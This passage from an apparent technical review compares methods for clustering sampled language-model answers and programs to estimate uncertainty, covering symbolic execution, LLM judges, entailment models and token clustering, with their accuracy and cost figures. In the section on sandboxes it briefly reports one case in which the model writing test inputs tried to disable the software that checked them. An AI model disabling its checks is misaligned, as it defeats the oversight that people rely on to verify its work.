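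### What does symbolic execution add?

Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of values. Each branch in the code adds a condition on the symbols, and a solver looks for values that satisfy the conditions and make two programs give different outputs. For a list `[x, y]` of two different numbers, the order-keeping program returns `[x, y]`, while the sorting program returns `[y, x]` if `y < x`. The solver only has to find two numbers that meet this condition, such as `x = 2` and `y = 1`.

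This can find differences that random inputs almost never expose. If two programs differ only when the input is exactly 48,611, that number appears in a condition in the code, and the solver can use it directly.

But the number of paths through a program grows quickly with loops and branches, so the search needs a limit. Sharma and David gave a tool called CrossHair ten seconds to compare each pair of programs, and put both in one cluster if it found no difference in that time. Complex programs are therefore more likely to be wrongly merged. Wei and colleagues allowed 30 seconds and still often ran out of time on complex programs. They also found that the tool may explore impossible inputs, such as a negative array length, unless someone specifies which inputs are valid.

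*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors* makes a different criticism, that symbolic execution separates equivalent programs if one uses a loop and the other uses recursion. This would be true of a method that compared every step the programs take, but Sharma and David describe a search for inputs on which the programs behave differently. That search would not separate programs merely because they reach the same output in different ways.

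For GPT-3.5, entropy from symbolic clusters correlated with the share of tests passed at −0.52 on medium problems and −0.49 on hard ones, nearly as strongly as on easy ones. Sharma and David then used the entropy to decide which programs to accept, and the decision was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% when they used the model's own probability. They report that only 0.01% of decisions accepted a wrong program, but this can't be correct, because even one such mistake on their 831-problem benchmark would be more than 0.1%. Their other percentages imply a rate of about 1.3%.

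### Was clustering necessary?

In Sharma and David's experiments on GPT-3.5, giving every sample the same weight worked nearly as well as using the model's probabilities, with correlations of −0.47 to −0.51. This suggests that most of the useful information came from the clusters. They left open whether the number of clusters alone would predict correctness. *Functional Entropy* later found that it did so about as well as entropy.

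Wei and colleagues compared execution-based clustering with predictive entropy, which treats every program text as a separate outcome. Across seven models, predictive entropy's correlation with correctness ranged from −0.43 to +0.27, so for some models higher entropy went with more correct programs. The correlation for semantic entropy, computed from the clusters, ranged from −0.60 to −0.74. Clustering was therefore needed to make entropy reliable across models on these programs. Uncertainty at the least certain token also predicted errors without clustering, with an AUROC of up to 0.80 on Python.

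### What does each test need?

The tests differ most in what they require to run. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a faulty or harmful program can't affect anything outside it.

| Test | What it needs | Main source of error | The duplicates example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | A judge model | Splitting equivalent programs, especially SQL queries | Depends on the judge and its instructions |
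| Shared inputs | A runtime, a sandbox and test inputs | Inputs that miss a difference | Separates the programs if an input is out of order |
| ProbeGen | A runtime, a sandbox, and a model to write inputs and filter differences | A search that stops too early, or a mistaken filter | Can separate them with `[3, 1, 3]` |
| Symbolic execution | A runtime, a sandbox, a suitable analysis tool and rules for valid inputs | Running out of time | Can separate them with `[2, 1]` |

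The sandbox matters even when the programs look harmless. In one ProbeGen run, the model assigned to write test inputs tried to disable the software that checked them. For SQL, the runtime also needs a database with suitable contents, because two queries that handle missing values differently can return the same results on a table that has none.

Of these tests, only a judge works when the code can't run, for example because it depends on a private database or uninstalled software. *Functional Entropy* recommends execution when a reliable environment and good tests are available. It also suggests a combination, untested in these studies, in which a judge proposes the clusters and the system runs programs only where the judge is unsure.

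## What does each method cost to run?

Drawing the samples usually costs much more than comparing them. Comparison is a large share of the total cost mainly when the samples are cheap and a language model does the comparing. Building and maintaining the test also takes work, about as much for a thousand prompts as for a million.

### How many comparisons does each test need?

Exact matching looks up each sample once, which takes almost no time. The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained runs once per sample, and comparing the resulting vectors takes only simple arithmetic.

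An entailment model reads samples in pairs, so its cost depends on how they fall into clusters. Number the clusters in the order they open, and let n(j) be the final size of cluster j. The sample that opens cluster j has already failed to match j − 1 representatives, and the program compares every later member with j of them. With K clusters in total,

comparisons = Σ j × n(j) − K, summed over all clusters j

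Entailment-based clustering takes 9 comparisons to group ten samples if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. If the program always checks entailment in both directions, each comparison takes two passes through the entailment model, for totals of 18 and 90. A language-model judge that decides in one call whether two outputs are equivalent needs only one call per comparison, half the number of passes.

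| Samples | Exact matching, lookups | Encoder, passes | Entailment, passes | Judge, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 8–20 | 4–10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 18–90 | 9–45 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 38–380 | 19–190 |
| N | N | N | 2(N − 1) to N(N − 1) | N − 1 to N(N − 1)/2 |

The most expensive prompts are therefore the ones where the model is least certain.

Under the strict rule, two answers can't match once one direction fails, so the program can stop early and skip the other direction. This can cut the 90 passes for ten different answers to 45, but it saves nothing when all ten agree, because every match needs both directions. Merging identical strings first often saves more. In the example about the capital of Australia, if "Canberra" comes first, the full procedure takes 20 passes. Stopping early reduces this to 18, and merging identical strings as well reduces it to 7. The program can't skip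 comparisons this way when it computes a score from the similarity of every pair, such as kernel language entropy, but it can still reuse results for identical strings.

Running the comparisons in parallel shortens the wait but can increase the number of calls. *Functional Entropy* sends its judge calls without waiting for each reply. With ten samples plus the original output, a program that sent every pair at once would make 55 calls, even though ten would be enough if all eleven outputs were equivalent.

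### How long do the steps take?

In Ye and colleagues' function-call study, eight models running on four A100 GPUs took about 40 minutes in total to generate one output for each of 1,240 requests, and three hours to generate ten for each. Ten times as many outputs took only 4.5 times as long, probably because the software can generate many outputs together and reuse its work on a shared prompt. Entailment clustering then added hours, whereas all the exact-match and syntax-tree scores took less than a minute per model and task to compute on a laptop.

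Entailment-based clustering can add little to the time spent sampling answers. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports how long several methods took on 3,610 short factual questions, with A100 processors for the methods that needed them. Drawing five extra answers per question took 14 to 29 minutes in total, depending on the model. Semantic entropy took 47 to 69 seconds longer than predictive entropy, which uses the same samples without clustering them, so the entailment step added about 3% to 8% to the running time.

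Whether clustering takes a minute or several hours probably depends more on hardware and batching than on the method itself. Clustering ten samples for each of 1,000 requests takes up to 90,000 passes. Run one after another at a tenth of a second each, these passes would take two and a half hours, but a graphics processor can handle many short pairs at once.

Running time also depends on the number of samples. With 20 samples per question, Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question for the entailment comparisons and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for their encoder. Most of this roughly thirtyfold difference arises because comparing every pair in both directions takes 380 passes, while the encoder takes 20.

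A system can request ten samples in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one, though ten samples still cost ten times as much as one. Chejarla measured a median of 0.69 seconds for one call to a hosted model, and estimated about 1.45 seconds for five parallel calls and 1.78 for ten.

### When does judging cost more than sampling?

*Functional Entropy* reports the cost of drawing ten extra programs per problem and having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which were equivalent. For GPT-4o on Python, sampling cost $0.036 per problem, and judging cost between $0.002, assuming ten calls per problem, and $0.010, assuming 55. The table gives costs per 1,000 problems.

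| Model and language | Ten samples | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SQL | $406 | $3–16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | $73 | $5–25 |
| GPT-4o, Python | $36 | $2–10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Python | $2 | $2–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Python | $5 | $9–50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Java | $0.57 | $1–6 |

*Functional Entropy* calls the judging costs modest, which is true for the expensive models. But in the last two rows, judging costs more than sampling even if all the programs are equivalent, and about ten times as much in the worst case. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Java shows the same pattern. These models have low per-token prices, while the judge's price is the same whichever model wrote the programs.

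Almost all of the judge's cost comes from its input, since its output is a single label. The cost therefore grows with the length of the programs but not with the length of the task description, which this judge isn't given. That probably helps explain why judging is such a small part of the cost for SQL, where the input to the model writing the query also includes a description of the database.

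### What does it cost to build and maintain a test?

An entailment model works on any pair of texts without new code, but a parser or normaliser has to fit the output format. Ye and colleagues needed two versions of the program that picks out the meaningful tokens in a function call, because seven of their models wrote calls in Python style and one wrote them in JSON.

Language models have reduced the effort this kind of work takes. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their Python version and ten example outputs in each format, and asked for the JSON version. The generated code selected nearly the same tokens as their own code, and the AUROC differed by 0.001 on average and by 0.004 at most.

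Matching rules also need upkeep. Chejarla points out that two answers that agreed under an old rule may disagree under a new one, so a record may show that the system acted on evidence that fails the new rule. The remedy is to store the rule's version with each decision and send any changed results to a reviewer.

A hosted judge has a different maintenance problem, because its decisions may not be repeatable. When Chejarla repeated temperature-0 calls to eight hosted models, the answer changed on 7.7% of questions. A system that has to justify its decisions later should therefore store both the judge's labels and the samples.

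Execution needs the most preparation. *Functional Entropy* lists the costs of sandboxes and test inputs but doesn't measure them, so there is no dollar figure to compare with the judge's.

### A budget for 100,000 prompts

The following budget compares short answers with Python programs written by GPT-4o. It rests on these assumptions:

- Ten samples cost $0.71 per 1,000 prompts for short answers, Chejarla's average over eight models and six question sets. For programs they cost $36, as in the table above.
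- An entailment pass takes 3 milliseconds for short answers, roughly the speed implied by Hoche and colleagues' timings, and 30 milliseconds for programs because they are much longer. The program runs both directions every time, on a processor that rents for $2 an hour.
- For short answers, each judge call reads 200 tokens and writes five, at the prices *Functional Entropy* used ($0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written). For programs, the judging costs are the measured ones.
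- The program clusters ten short answers per prompt, or ten programs plus the original.

| Cost for 100,000 prompts | Short answers | Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing ten samples | $71 | $3,600 |
| Exact matching | Almost $0 | Almost $0 |
| Entailment model | $3–15 | $33–183 |
| Language-model judge | $65–326 | $200–1,000 |

For short answers, the judge can cost more than four times as much as the samples, so merging identical strings before calling it is worthwhile. For programs, the judge adds only 6% to 28% to the cost of sampling, so a cheaper test saves little, and an entailment model gives almost no useful signal on code.

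Labour can cost more than running the judge. Suppose an engineer spends a day, costing $600, writing a normaliser that makes the judge unnecessary for short answers. The normaliser saves that much after about 180,000 prompts if the samples always differ and 920,000 if they always agree, so the judge is cheaper for a smaller project.

### How much accuracy do cheaper methods lose?

The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. In *Functional Entropy*, AUROC with five samples was within 0.01 to 0.02 of AUROC with ten in most settings, though on function calls the reduction lowered AUROC by 0.03. Using five samples halves the computation for sampling and reduces the number of judge calls from between 10 and 55 to between 5 and 15.

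Choosing more varied samples can both save money and improve accuracy. The next table gives Chejarla's results with normalised exact matching, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice, arithmetic and short factual questions. Every method used the models' stated confidence to break ties.

| Answers compared | Cost per 1,000 questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 samples from one model | $0.21 | 0.808 |
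| 5 samples from one model | $0.35 | 0.824 |
| 10 samples from one model | $0.71 | 0.829 |
| 3 samples from two models | $0.21 | 0.849 |
| Contract, anchor and two further answers | $0.21 | 0.852 |

The contract did better than ten samples from one model at 29% of the cost, because a reworded prompt or a second model is less likely than another sample to repeat a mistake. However, running a second model takes extra work.

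Drawing more answers only when the first few disagreed did not help here. Chejarla drew three samples from one model and made two more calls if they differed. This method cost $0.23 per 1,000 questions and had an AUROC of only 0.805. When a model repeats the same mistake three times, the samples agree and the system never makes the extra calls.

Cao and colleagues avoid sampling altogether by clustering tokens instead of answers. Before the model answers any questions, a program sorts its vocabulary into 16,000 groups of tokens with similar internal representations, such as "TV" and "television". This takes between 48 seconds and 34 minutes and is needed only once per model. When the model then writes an answer, the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in the same group as the chosen one. It also includes tokens that match the beginning of the remaining text, so "tele" counts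 towards "television". The uncertainty score is

U = 1 − Π q(t), multiplied over the tokens t of the answer

where q(t) is the summed probability at token t. If a one-token answer is "television" with probability 0.6, and "TV" has probability 0.3, the score is 0.1 instead of 0.4.

| Method | Average AUROC | Time added to ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, five extra samples | 0.773 | 187–480% |
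| Probability of one answer | 0.781 | – |
| Token clustering, one answer | 0.809 | 0.5–7.3% |

The averages cover six models and three sets of short factual questions. Token clustering beat semantic entropy in all 18 combinations of model and question set, so on these questions it saved nearly all the extra time without losing accuracy. The comparison may understate how well semantic entropy usually performs, because it used few samples and a temperature of only 0.5.

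The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and internal representations, which are usually unavailable for closed models. Its groups also don't depend on context, so they can combine words that mean the same thing in one sentence but not in another. Cao and colleagues left numerals out of the groups because two numbers can have similar representations without being equal. Longer prose would be harder to handle, since two sentences can state the same fact in a different order, and grouping alternatives for one token at a time can't account for that.
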